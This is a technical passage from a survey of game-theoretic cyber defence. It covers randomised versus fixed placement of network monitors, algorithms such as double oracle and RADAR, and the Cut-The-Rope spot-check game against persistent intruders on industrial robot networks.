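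At even odds, L and R are equally good for the follower, but the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays R and 0.5 if the follower plays L. The usual definition, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under that assumption, committing never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, because the leader can always commit to its Nash strategy. Every choice the follower makes in the Nash equilibrium is still a best response to that strategy.

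If ties go against the defender, an optimal commitment may not exist. Lin and colleagues give an example with one route and one target, where the attacker can also stay away. If there is no attack, both get 0. An attack on the unmonitored route gives the defender −1 and the attacker 1. An attack on the monitored route gives the defender 3 and the attacker −1, so the defender does best when the attacker attacks and is caught.

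Let *p* be the probability of monitoring the route. An attack is worth 1 − 2*p* to the attacker and −1 + 4*p* to the defender. When *p* is below 1/2, the attacker attacks, and the defender's payoff rises towards 1 as *p* approaches 1/2. At *p* = 1/2 the attacker is indifferent and, if ties are broken against the defender, does not attack, so the defender's payoff drops to 0. The defender can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot reach it.

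At *p* = 0.49 the defender already gets 0.96, but the attacker gains only 0.02 from attacking, so a slightly more cautious attacker would not attack. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this kind of fragility is normal outside zero-sum games. When payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the optimal commitment is, with probability 1, either a fixed choice to which the follower has only one best response, or a mix to which the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. Von Stengel and Zamir had already shown that in almost all games the leader can get arbitrarily close to the optimal payoff by adjusting the mix slightly. Bulinski and colleagues accept this but warn that a leader who stays too close to the tie between the follower's responses can lose a lot if the follower responds slightly imperfectly.

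In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks ties, because two routes that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. This does not contradict the random-payoff result, because drawing both players' payoffs at random produces a zero-sum game with probability zero. Tie-breaking also matters little in games that are nearly zero-sum. If the defender's loss differs from the attacker's gain by at most ε for every combination of placement and route, a switch between tied routes can increase the defender's loss by at most 2ε.

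Outside zero-sum games, the defender also has to choose between minimising the attacker's best payoff and maximising their own guaranteed payoff. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker finds three targets equally attractive and the defender can protect only one. To minimise the attacker's best payoff, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3. To maximise their own guaranteed payoff, the defender covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, because catching the attacker is worth more to them at some targets than at others.

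Korzhyk and colleagues also found a large class of games in which every optimal commitment for the defender is a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender does not need to know whether the attacker is watching. In these games, the attacker hits one target, and a patrol that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group. The result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and Lin and colleagues note that it does not directly cover attackers who choose routes past several sensors. A defender of a computer network can't rely on this result unless the game is at least close to zero-sum.

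### The dispute over randomising

Kouam and Rass object to randomising because staff need clear instructions and may find random ones hard to carry out. In their six-node example, ruling out randomising raises the chance of success for an intruder who learns the defender's policy from 0.40 to 0.80.

A fixed placement does no harm while it stays secret. A monitor that is always on B leaves a chance of 0.40 against an attacker who picks a short route by tossing a coin, the same as the random draw. But an intruder who watches for a few weeks, or who talks to someone in the security team, may discover that the monitor never moves. The random draw still guarantees 0.40 even if the attacker knows everything about it except the current result.

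A randomised policy can meet the reasonable need for clear staff instructions. A short program draws the placement at random, and the staff receive an order such as "monitor C this week". The list of possible orders can also be short. The example network needs only two, and Xu shows that a defender protecting *n* targets in a zero-sum game never has to mix more than *n* + 1 placements.

Physical security agencies already randomise their schedules. Los Angeles International Airport used a system called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads to its terminals and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshal Service used one called IRIS to assign marshals to flights, even though each marshal's tour has to end where it began. Bulinski and colleagues list other deployed systems based on Stackelberg games, for Coast Guard patrols, fare inspections on public transport and wildlife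 protection. These deployments show that large organisations can carry out randomised schedules under awkward practical constraints, which Kouam and Rass doubt. The deployments do not prove that randomising reduces attacks.

The comparison has limits, because a patrol is easier to move than some network sensors. McCann and Dahan recommend randomising especially where the defender can move sensors regularly, which isn't possible with a hardware sensor that needs an engineer and a maintenance window. But the scarce resource is often the analysts' time, and a defender who already collects logs from both B and C can randomly choose which machine's logs the analysts examine closely.

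An optimal strategy may also leave much of the deployment fixed. In one of McCann and Dahan's examples, a network has 16 components in separate groups of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1. The attacker can hit ten components at once, and the defender has four sensors, each able to cover one group. In their solution, the least accurate sensor stays on the group of two, and the single component goes unwatched. The other three sensors always cover the three largest groups, but the defender randomizes among three ways of assigning them so that each of these groups has the same average chance of detection. If the sensors were equally accurate, the defender would not have to move any of them.

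Rotating through the placements in a fixed order would not be a safe substitute for drawing them at random. An attacker who worked out the order would know the next placement in advance, and the result would be the same as the pure Stackelberg result.

Allowing random draws seems better than ruling them out from the start, because the defender can then compute both results and keep the fixed placement if the difference is too small to justify the trouble.

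### When a fixed placement loses nothing

The difference is sometimes zero, most clearly when the network has a choke point, a node that lies on every route. Suppose all the routes in the example network passed through a gateway G before they split, with the same chances of success as before. A perfect monitor on G would stop every attack.

Always monitoring G is optimal even if the monitor misses some intruders, as long as it would be no more accurate on another machine. Suppose it catches 60% of the intruders who pass it. Wherever the defender puts this single monitor, each route keeps at least 40% of the chance of success it would have with no monitor, so the attacker can always succeed with probability at least 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 on a short route. Monitoring G holds the attacker to exactly 0.32, so no random choice of machine can do better. Choosing B or C with equal probability would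 leave the attacker with a 0.56 chance of success.

A general test of whether a fixed placement is optimal uses the attacker's best routes against it. If some mix of placements makes all of those routes worse for the attacker at once, the defender gains by shifting a little probability to that mix. Otherwise, the fixed placement is optimal. In the example network, a monitor on B fails the test because the attacker's only best route is then through C, and moving any probability to C makes that route worse. The monitor on G passes because no mix makes both short routes any worse for the attacker.

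A large enough budget can have the same effect as a choke point. The table gives the attacker's chance in the original example network, with perfect monitors and no gateway:

| Monitors (*h*) | Best fixed placement, seen by the attacker | Best random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With two monitors, the best fixed placement is B and C, which leaves the long route open. The best random draw places them on B and C with probability 8/15, on B and D with probability 7/30, and on C and D with probability 7/30. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.19 on each of the three routes. With three monitors, the defender can block every route permanently and has no reason to move them.

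Real attack graphs can be close to either extreme. Kouam and Rass's graph for the MiR100, a mobile industrial robot, has few routes that avoid the main bottlenecks, and one node is on every path from one of the four entry points to three of the four targets. Kouam and Rass computed the best fixed placement against an attacker who sees it and against one who treats every placement as equally likely. The placements and the attacker's chances of success were the same in both cases.

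This agreement implies that randomising would not help the defender on the MiR100 graph, although Kouam and Rass do not draw that conclusion. The uninformed attacker follows a single plan, and the reported chance is that plan's chance of success against the placement that best stops it. Any attacker could guarantee at least that chance by following the same plan, so the value of the game cannot be lower. The value also cannot be higher than the chance of success for the attacker who sees the placement, because the fixed placement holds any attacker to at most that chance. Since the two figures are equal, the value equals both, and a fixed placement achieves it.

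On the graph of the Unguard demonstration system, no single node lies on all the routes, and the two calculations give different results. Randomising may therefore help, but by no more than the gap between the two results. Any defender can make the same comparison to find an upper limit on the gain from randomising, without computing the best random draw.

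## Computing the choice when placements and routes are too many to list

The best random draw is the solution to a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probability $x_s$ of each placement *s* and a ceiling *v* on the attacker's payoff:

$$\min_{x,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s x_s\,u(s,r) \le v \;\text{ for every route } r, \qquad \sum_s x_s = 1, \qquad x_s \ge 0$$

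Each route adds one constraint, which keeps the attacker's payoff on that route at or below *v*. The example network has three:

$$0.80\,(x_C + x_D + x_E) \le v, \qquad 0.80\,(x_B + x_D + x_E) \le v, \qquad 0.35\,(x_B + x_C) \le v$$

The smallest *v* that satisfies them all is 0.40, with $x_B = x_C = 1/2$. Every linear program has a companion program called its dual, and the unknowns in this program's dual are the probabilities of the attacker's routes. Solving the program therefore gives both players' optimal mixes.

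The program can be very large because it has one unknown for each placement and one constraint for each route. A defender who can monitor 10 of 100 machines has about 1.7 × 10¹³ placements. Storing the payoffs for a single route, at eight bytes each, would take about 138 terabytes. The number of routes can grow exponentially too. Suppose an intruder has to pass through 30 stages of two machines each, and can move from either machine in one stage to either machine in the next. These 60 machines allow more than a billion routes. McCann and Dahan faced a program with about 1.54 × 10²⁶ unknowns when they placed ten sensors of differing accuracy in a network with 420 possible locations.

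### The best route past a known placement

A defender can evaluate a single placement without listing the routes, because the attacker's best route is the shortest path under the logarithmic step lengths $-\ln(1-p_i)$. Suppose every node in the example network has a sensor, and that these sensors catch 60% of intruders at B, 40% at C, 20% at D and 30% at E. Ignoring the chance that the intruder runs out of time, the routes compare as follows:

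| Route | Chance of escape | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Through B | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Through C | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Through D and E | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.223 + 0.357 = 0.580 |

The route through C is the shortest and the safest for the attacker. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, works outwards from the start, finalising the distance to the nearest remaining node at each step. In the network with a billion routes, it would process 60 machines and about 120 arrows. A node with a perfect monitor has infinite length, so the algorithm drops it. Lin and colleagues extend the method to several entry points and targets, and it agreed with an exhaustive search in all 500 of their test cases.

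### Choosing a fixed placement

Finding the best fixed placement is much harder than evaluating one. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work on every network. It is NP-hard even with one entry point, identical perfect sensors and zero-sum payoffs, although their proof lets the attacker attack several targets at once.

In the proof, sensors sit on links, and cutting off any single target takes *M* sensors. If two targets are linked, cutting off both takes two fewer sensors than cutting off each separately, because neither then needs protection from the other. Cutting off *r* targets therefore takes *rM* sensors minus twice the number of links among those targets. This total is smallest, at *rM* − *r*(*r* − 1), when all *r* targets link to one another. A defender who could always find the best placement for that many sensors could also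 tell whether a graph contains *r* nodes that all link to one another, which is the clique problem and is known to be NP-hard.

Kouam and Rass compute fixed placements with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the defender monitors node *i* and 0 otherwise, and let $v_j$ be the attacker's best chance of success from node *j*. The attacker's chance of getting past node *i* to *j* and then succeeding depends on $v_j(1-x_i)$, a product of two unknowns, which a linear program does not allow. Kouam and Rass replace the product with a new unknown *w* and add the constraints

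$$0 \le w \le 1 - x_i, \qquad v_j - x_i \le w \le v_j + x_i$$

If $x_i = 0$, these force $w$ to equal $v_j$, and if $x_i = 1$, they force it to be 0. The program has one yes-or-no unknown for each machine, however many placements there are. A solver can discard whole groups of placements that cannot beat the best one it has found, though in the worst case it still takes exponential time. For attackers who know nothing about the placement, Kouam and Rass check every placement. This is easy for the 98,280 placements of five monitors on the Unguard graph, but at a million placements a second, 10 monitors among 100 machines would take about 200 days.

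A greedy method adds monitors one at a time, each where it helps most. It can fail badly against an attacker who sees the placement. With two monitors to place in the example network, putting them on B and C would cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.35. But the first monitor alone leaves that chance at 0.80 wherever it is placed, so a greedy method that stops when no single addition helps would place none.

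Lin and colleagues' algorithm, RADAR (Resource-Aware Downgrading with Adaptive Refinement), works in the opposite direction. It starts with the strongest sensor everywhere and removes or downgrades sensors until the placement fits the budget, giving priority to changes that save a lot of resources and lose little security. In the example network, it would first remove D or E, because the one that remains still blocks the long route. It would then remove the other, because opening the long route gives the attacker only 0.35, while opening a short one gives 0.80. That leaves B and C, the best fixed placement. RADAR then tries upgrades and swaps, recomputing the attacker's best routes each time, until none of them helps.

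Lin and colleagues compared RADAR with exact search in 3,500 cases on networks of four to eight nodes. They measured each method's gap from the optimal payoff as a percentage of the range between the defender's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The mean gap was 3.64% for RADAR and 42.85% for the greedy method. RADAR found an optimal placement in 47.3% of cases, but its worst gap was 48.36%. On the eight-node networks, exact search evaluated 56,810 placements on average and took 69 milliseconds, while RADAR evaluated 412 and took 0.6 milliseconds. Exact search is therefore the better choice for networks this small. RADAR would be useful on much larger networks, but its gap there is unknown.

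### Why the shortcut fails against a mixed strategy

The shortest-path method needs a known placement. Suppose a route passes through two consecutive machines, and the defender tosses a coin to decide which one gets a single perfect monitor. The intruder always meets the monitor, so the true chance of escape is 0. But each machine has a 1/2 chance of being unmonitored, and multiplying these chances gives 1/4.

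For this one route, different lengths would fix the error. Lin and colleagues give an example in which no set of lengths works. An intruder passes through two stages, each with an upper and a lower machine, and the defender has two perfect monitors. The defender tosses one coin to decide whether to monitor both upper machines or both lower ones. An intruder who stays on the same level in both stages escapes half the time, while one who switches levels is always caught.

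No set of separate escape factors can reproduce these figures. The two upper factors would have to multiply to 1/2, as would the two lower ones, so all four would be above zero. A route that switches levels would then have some chance of escape, but its actual chance is zero. An attacker who multiplied the separate chances would get 1/4 for each of the four routes and think them equally good.

Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best route against a mixed strategy is NP-hard, even if the defender randomizes over only a short list of placements. Finding the defender's best response to a mix of routes is also NP-hard, because choosing *h* machines that lie on as many of the likely routes as possible is a version of the maximum coverage problem. For attackers who can switch routes during the attack, Tan and colleagues give efficient index rules for some attack graphs and prove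 that the problem is NP-hard for another kind.

### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003 for zero-sum games with too many options to list. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. The method starts with a short list of options for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game that contains only the listed options.
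2. Find the attacker's best response, among all routes, to the defender's mix in the small game. Do the same for the defender, among all placements.
3. Add each best response to its player's list if it improves on the result of the small game. If neither does, stop.

The example network takes three rounds if each list starts with B alone:

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Value of the small game | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response |
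|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | 0 | C, giving 0.80 | B, giving 0 |
| 2 | B | B, C | 0.80 | C, giving 0.80 | C, giving 0 |
| 3 | B, C | B, C | 0.40 | B or C, giving 0.40 | B or C, giving 0.40 |

In the first round, the defender can only monitor B and the attacker can only go through B, so every attack fails. The attacker's best response is to go through C, so the method adds that route to the attacker's list. In the second round, the attacker always goes through C. The defender's best response is to monitor C, so the method adds that placement to the defender's list.

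In the third round, both players choose the even mix of B and C. The long route would give the attacker a chance of only 0.35, and a monitor on D or E would raise the attacker's chance to 0.80, so the method stops without adding D or E to the defender's list.

The two mixes are a Nash equilibrium of the full game, and therefore optimal, because neither player can gain by switching to any option, listed or not. The method always finishes because each round adds at least one option and the number of options is finite, though in the worst case it would add them all.

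Each round also limits the value of the full game. The value can be no higher than the attacker's payoff from a best response to the defender's current mix, because the defender can concede at most that much by playing the mix, and no lower than the payoff the attacker's current mix guarantees against the defender's best response. In the example, the limits are 0 and 0.80 for two rounds and then meet at 0.40. On a larger network, a defender who runs out of time still knows how far the current mix could be from the optimum.

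Those limits depend on exact best responses, and missing one of the attacker's routes does more harm than missing a good placement for the defender. A missed placement leaves the defender with a valid guarantee that is not the best available, but a missed route may make the guarantee false. Suppose the search in the example network never found the route through C. The method would then monitor B about 70% of the time and D the rest, and would calculate the attacker's chance as 0.24. The true chance would be 0.80, because the route through C would never be monitored.

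### Double oracle on larger networks

*A Stackelberg Game Model for Botnet Traffic Exfiltration* (Nguyen, Wellman and Singh, 2017) applies the method to botnets, which are groups of machines under an attacker's control. The attacker chooses which machines to compromise and sends stolen data through them to a server outside the network. A detector anywhere on the path stops the data. Finding either player's best response is NP-hard, and the paper's algorithm, ORANI, solves both problems exactly with mixed-integer programs.

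ORANI needed only about 19 rounds on random networks, so a small number of options was enough to solve the game. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of nodes, because each round includes two NP-hard problems. Similarly, Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Layered Graph Security Games*, found that the optimal mixes in games of pursuit and patrol used a tiny share of the possible paths. The values of the targets and the shape of the network often affected running time more than the network's size did.

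Nguyen and colleagues also tested ORANI on 24-node samples from the networks of ten internet providers. The defender's expected loss averaged about 0.67, compared with 1.00 for detectors placed uniformly at random. Replacing both exact oracles with greedy ones raised the loss by about 7%. The greedy versions did better when they assumed that the attacker could compromise 40% of the machines rather than the true 20%. Nguyen and colleagues had expected this, because the greedy attacker came closer to optimal play as its resources grew. When exact best responses take too long to compute, overestimating the attacker's resources may partly make up for the routes that a greedy search misses.

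In some games even the payoffs are hard to compute. *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) considers malware that spreads at random from machine to machine, where the defender wants to detect an outbreak before it reaches a given size. Even for one placement and one attack, computing the exact chance of detection is as hard as a large class of counting problems. Tang's double oracle algorithm estimates this chance from random samples and uses an approximate best response for the defender.

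Lin and colleagues replace both exact oracles with faster searches in their restricted-game method, RGR. RADAR generates the candidate placements. The attacker's candidate routes come from two sources, and RGR calculates the true average payoff of each. One source takes the best route against each placement in the defender's mix. These routes are not enough on their own, because a route can be best on average without being best against any single placement. If the long route in the example network succeeded with probability 0.50, it would be the attacker's best choice against an even mix of B and C, but against either placement alone the open short route would give 0.80. In tests, the routes from this source included a true best response only 53.8% of the time.

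The other source averages the logarithmic lengths over the defender's mix and takes the shortest few paths. This ranks routes by the geometric mean of their escape chances, which is the wrong average but tends to produce good routes. With eight such candidates for each target, the routes from the two sources together included a best response in 992 of 1,000 cases.

Lin and colleagues then compared the defender's payoff under RGR with the payoff from the fully listed game. The mean difference was 0.466% of the payoff range for Nash equilibrium and 0.433% for mixed Stackelberg equilibrium, with 500 runs of each. The largest differences were 15.69% and 4.34%, respectively. The comparisons used networks of at most eight nodes and games that were not zero-sum. Such games can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, so part of the Nash difference may come from the two methods finding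 different equilibria. This could not cause a difference in a zero-sum game, where every equilibrium gives the defender the same payoff.

On networks of nine and ten nodes, Lin and colleagues had no full solution to compare with RGR's answer, so they could only check whether any option generated by RGR's own searches would improve on it. Passing this check doesn't prove the answer correct, because a search may miss the same option twice. The answer in the run with the 15.69% difference passed. On irregular ten-node networks, the Nash version finished only 87 of 100 runs.

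### Networks that are easier than they look

Some games have a short description despite their enormous lists. Expected time allows this because delays add up, so only the monitoring probabilities $m_j$ matter. Write $z_j$ for the attacker's shortest expected time to node *j*. With step times $t_j$ and monitor delays $d_j$ as before, the defender solves

$$\max \; z_T \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_j \le z_i + t_j + m_j d_j \;\text{ for every arrow } i \to j$$

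with $z_A = 0$, each $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the $m_j$ adding up to *h*. The program has one constraint for each arrow instead of one for each route, so the network with a billion routes needs only about 120, besides the budget. Any such set of probabilities corresponds to some mix of complete placements, so the defender can carry it out. Černý and colleagues draw the same line in their games. If the attacker pays a penalty at each encounter and carries on, an efficient method exists, but if one encounter ends the attack, the problem is NP-hard in general.

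The problem can also be easy when monitors are perfect, because a version of the minimum-cut argument for packet sampling applies. A cover is a set of machines that together touch every route, and a packing is a set of routes that share no machines. Placing *h* monitors evenly at random over a cover of *c* machines catches the attacker with probability at least *h*/*c*. An attacker who picks at random from a packing of *k* routes is caught with probability at most *h*/*k*. For routes from one start to one target, the smallest cover and the largest packing have the same size, by Menger's theorem, so the two bounds match. If all unwatched routes are equally good for the attacker, they give the exact value of the game. In the network with 30 stages, the two machines of any one stage form a cover, so one monitor catches half of all attacks.

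If the routes are not equally good, the upper and lower bounds can differ. In the example network, spreading the monitor evenly over B, C and D limits the attacker to 2/3 × 0.80 = 0.53. An attacker who chooses evenly between the two short routes guarantees 0.40. The value is therefore between 0.40 and 0.53, and the double oracle method gives 0.40.

Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, use covers for a related problem in which each sensor location watches a group of vulnerable components. Finding the smallest cover in this problem is NP-hard, but modern solvers have found it for networks with more than 100,000 nodes and components. McCann and Dahan extend the approach to sensors of differing accuracy. They find a smallest cover and assign any component that several locations could watch to one of them, so that the groups no longer overlap. They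 then rotate the sensors among the groups using a formula that is exact when groups don't overlap.

On the 420-location network, a real distribution network in Kentucky, the smallest cover had 19 locations and the whole calculation took 0.11 seconds. McCann and Dahan compared the result with exact solutions for an attacker who hits only one of the 492 components. They computed these by column generation, which is similar to double oracle but lists all the attacks at the start and adds only placements as needed. The heuristic came close to the optimum, but the gap widened as the number of sensors rose from one to ten because the heuristic ignores the benefit of watching one component from several places. If the attacker can hit several components at once, exact column generation becomes impractical. The defender can still check the guarantee exactly by adding up the chances of escape for the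 most exposed components, but won't know whether a better strategy exists.

### Thousands of machines

Vaněk and colleagues solved larger problems with GRANDE, a greedy algorithm for dividing packet inspection among machines. It finds the attacker's best attack, adds a little inspection where that weakens the attack most for the resources used, and repeats until the resources run out. The attacker's best response is easy to compute because the network fixes the path between each source and target. The largest problem had 2,000 nodes, 200 possible sources and 20 targets, and took about 50 hours to solve.

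Vaněk and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee of at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the optimum in the zero-sum game. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, where each extra unit of inspection helps less than the one before. But an extra unit can help more than the one before when the attacker sees a fixed placement and changes plans, as happens with monitors on B and C in the example network. The measured errors therefore seem a better guide. They averaged under 10% when GRANDE adjusted inspection in steps of 1% of a machine's traffic, and under 5% with steps of 0.1%. Those tests used only two sources and two targets, and measured the error against the game with penalties for detection.

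A simulator can represent attacks too complicated for a table of payoffs because they involve software flaws, partial information and many moves on each side. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) keeps the double oracle loop but trains a neural network to play each best response. Its method, MetaDOAR, scores every device, then considers actions only on the few with the highest scores. The number it keeps grows with the logarithm of the network's size, from one device out of 10 to four out of 10,000. It also stores earlier evaluations and reuses them when the situation looks similar.

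At 1,000 devices, MetaDOAR's average payoff per device was 0.140, against 0.070 for the earlier method it builds on. At 10,000 devices, the figures were 0.010 and 0.006. The error bars come from only two training runs. The payoffs are also hard to interpret as a measure of defence, because Lanier and Vorobeychik define the game as zero-sum but describe averaging the attacker's and defender's payoffs, which would always give zero in a strictly zero-sum game.

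The MetaDOAR paper proves a limit on the harm from ignoring most devices. If considering only the chosen devices loses at most ε in any single decision, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.99, the total can be up to 100 times the largest single-decision loss, which nobody has measured. The proof also assumes that every action is evaluated perfectly, and it leaves out errors from training and from reusing stored results. A trained attacker that fails to break the defence may have missed a route that works, so MetaDOAR's results on large networks do not give the defender a guarantee.

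## Spot checks against an intruder whose position is unknown

So far, the intruder in the example network has started at A. In practice, a defender rarely knows where an intruder is, or whether there is one. Someone who broke in months ago may already control a machine next to the target. This uncertainty changes which machines are worth watching, because a monitor near the entrance misses every intruder who has already got past it.

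### The Cut-The-Rope game

*Cut-The-Rope* (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019) models this problem as a game against advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are patient, targeted intrusions that stay hidden until the attacker is ready to do damage. The "rope" is the trail of backdoors the intruder leaves while taking over one node after another along a route. Each backdoor makes it easy to come back and prepare the next step.

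The defender can't see which nodes the intruder has taken, but can push the intruder back by inspecting the right one. A spot check can involve changing passwords, scanning for malware or reinstalling a machine from a clean copy. In each round, the intruder advances a random number of steps while the defender is away, and then the defender inspects one node. If the intruder has already taken that node, they lose it and every node they took after it, and fall back to the node just before it. Otherwise nothing changes. The game ends with the defender's loss when the intruder reaches the target.

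Suppose an intruder in the example network has reached E by way of D. Inspecting E sends them back to D, and inspecting D sends them back to A. Inspecting B or C has no effect. The defender usually can't tell which of these has happened, because a routine password change may close a backdoor that nobody knew about, as *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) points out.

The payoff is the intruder's chance of reaching the target, however long they spend elsewhere in the network. Rass and colleagues contrast this with FlipIt, an earlier game about how long each side controls a resource. An intruder can do enormous damage by controlling a power plant's cooling system for a few minutes, but does none by spending months inside a decoy.

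In the original game, the defender inspects at fixed intervals, such as once every working day. The number of steps the intruder takes between inspections follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. An intruder who averages two steps a day takes none on 13.5% of days, one on 27.1%, two on 27.1%, and five or more on 5.3%.

### How far an intruder gets between inspections

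A security team that works around the clock may inspect at irregular times. *Game-theoretic APT defense* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2023) added this case, which has a simple formula. In this model, the intruder takes an average of *a* steps per day, the defender makes an average of *d* inspections per day, and neither rate depends on how long ago the last step or inspection was.

The intruder is then in a race with the defender. The probability density for the next step to come after time *t* is $ae^{-at}$, and the probability that no inspection has come by then is $e^{-dt}$. So the next step comes before the next inspection with probability

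$$\int_0^\infty a e^{-at}\, e^{-dt}\, dt = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

After each step the race starts again on the same terms. An intruder who needs *L* steps has to win it *L* times in a row, so

$$P(N \ge L) = \left(\frac{a}{a+d}\right)^L$$

where *N* is the number of steps between two inspections. Kouam and Rass get the same result by averaging the Poisson distribution over all possible gaps between inspections.

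| Steps per day (*a*) | Inspections per day (*d*) | Chance of at least two steps | Chance of at least five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.132 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.031 |

Doubling the inspection rate cuts the chance that the intruder completes two steps by 44% and the chance of completing five by 76%, so frequent inspections help most when the intruder has many steps left. These chances depend only on the ratio of the inspection rate to the intruder's rate of progress, so inspecting twice as often exactly offsets an intruder who works twice as fast.

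Irregular inspections can be worse for the defender than regular ones at the same average rate. If the defender inspects exactly once a day, an intruder who starts just after an inspection and averages two steps a day completes two steps before the next inspection with probability 0.594 and five with probability 0.053. Compared with the first row of the table, the regular schedule is worse for the defender on short routes and better on long ones. This is because random gaps between inspections are often too short for the intruder to complete even a short route, but a few are long enough to complete a long one.

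The figures of 0.80 and 0.35 in the example network match a Poisson count with an average of three steps, if the short routes take two steps and the long one takes four. The long route has only three arrows, so one of them would have to count as two steps. The two figures don't come from the race formula, since any ratio of rates that gave 0.80 for two steps would give 0.64 for four.

The formula covers a single interval, and an intruder can try again after each inspection. If every interval gave the intruder an independent 0.132 chance of success, they would need 7.6 intervals on average and would have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding within ten. These spot checks slow an intruder down, but they stop the attack only if an inspection also leads the defender to find and remove the intruder.

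### A copy of the intruder at every possible start

The formula requires the number of steps the intruder has left, which the defender does not know. Cut-The-Rope therefore assumes a copy of the intruder at every node except the target. All the copies head for the target, and the defender chooses inspections to keep them away from it. If the defender has no evidence about where the intruder is, each copy gets the same weight.

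Rass and colleagues describe the payoff as the chance that at least one copy arrives, but they calculate the average chance across the copies. That average is the right figure for one intruder who is equally likely to be anywhere. In the example network, with *a* = 2, *d* = 1 and one step per arrow, the average is 0.58 when nobody is watching. If there were five real intruders acting independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 0.99.

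Not knowing where the intruder starts can reverse the earlier advice. Suppose the defender puts one perfect monitor on B, C, D or E, and each copy of the intruder sees it and takes its own best route. A monitor on C gives the same average as one on B, and one on D does worse than either.

| Intruder's position | No monitor | Monitor on B | Monitor on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
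| B | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| E | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

A monitor on E was useless when every attack started at A, but it is the best choice when the intruder's position is unknown, because it stops intruders at both D and E. Always monitoring E is at least as good as any random choice of machine. Moving some probability from E to B and C would lose more against intruders at D and E than it would gain against those at A, B and C.

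A choke point can also become a less useful place to monitor when the intruder's position is unknown. A perfect monitor on a gateway G that lay on every route stopped all attacks from A. If the intruder may already be past G, a monitor there leaves the attack with an average chance of success of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for a monitor on E.

These averages assume that every position is equally likely, which nobody has measured. An intruder at B has a 0.67 chance against a defender who always watches E. If the defender instead watched B, C or E with probability 1/3 each, the average would rise from 0.36 to 0.39, but the intruder's chance would be at most 0.44 from any position. That seems a good trade-off for a defender who doubts the equal weights, and it restores the kind of guarantee that makes zero-sum models attractive.

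### Cut-The-Rope on two robots

The 2019 paper applied the game to a network with ten nodes and eight routes to a database server. Every route passed through the same software flaw on the server, so the best policy was always to check there. When the defender could inspect only certain remote connections, the best policy was to choose randomly among four of them, which left the intruder with a 14.6% chance of being at the target. The 2023 study found that three routes in the original program contained steps that did not exist in the graph. After the correction, the best policy for the restricted case was to choose randomly between two locations, and the intruder's chance fell to about 12.4%. The best policy for the unrestricted case was still to check the server flaw.

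The researchers then studied two industrial robots whose attack graphs came from professional security assessments. The graph for MARA, a modular robotic arm, has 11 nodes, including one entry point and two targets. The graph for the MiR100 has 16 nodes and includes information about known vulnerabilities, which the researchers used to estimate how hard each step was. They merged each robot's targets into one and solved the game for both fixed and random inspection times.

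For comparison, they simulated a defender who inspects every node with equal probability while each copy takes the shortest or easiest route. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, gives the intruder's chance of reaching a target:

| Robot and inspection times | Optimised checks | Uniformly random checks |
|---|---|---|
| MARA, fixed | 12.8% | 30.6% |
| MARA, random | 7.4% | 17.8% |
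| MiR100, fixed | 7.7% | 29.8% |
| MiR100, random | 2.4% | 11.0% |

On MARA, choosing the right nodes to inspect helped the defender more than inspecting more often. The intruder's chance of success was 7.4% against a defender who checked the best nodes, and 11.2% against one who made three times as many checks at uniformly random nodes.

The recommended allocation of checks also depended little on how fast the intruder moved relative to the defender. As the inspection rate on MARA tripled, the share of checks at the most important node fell only from 46% to 39%, and nearly all the rest stayed at the same two other nodes. A defender who misjudges the intruder's speed may therefore still check nearly the right places, but will get the risk wrong.

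The percentages themselves are less reliable, because they are not chances of taking at least the required number of steps. The game's formula takes the probability of making exactly enough steps to land on the target, and divides it by the total probability of landing anywhere on the route. With *a* = 2 and *d* = 1, a copy two steps from the target scores

$$\frac{4/27}{9/27 + 6/27 + 4/27} = \frac{4}{19} \approx 0.21$$

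instead of 0.444. An intruder with time to spare would simply stop on reaching the target, so 0.444 seems the better estimate and the published percentages probably understate the risk. The formula also lets an inspection block a node for the whole round, even if the intruder has not reached it yet, so a spot check works like a perfect sensor that stays in place.

Another problem with the MiR100 figures for random inspection times is that the printed formula sets an exploit's speed to the reciprocal of its chance of success, which makes harder exploits faster.

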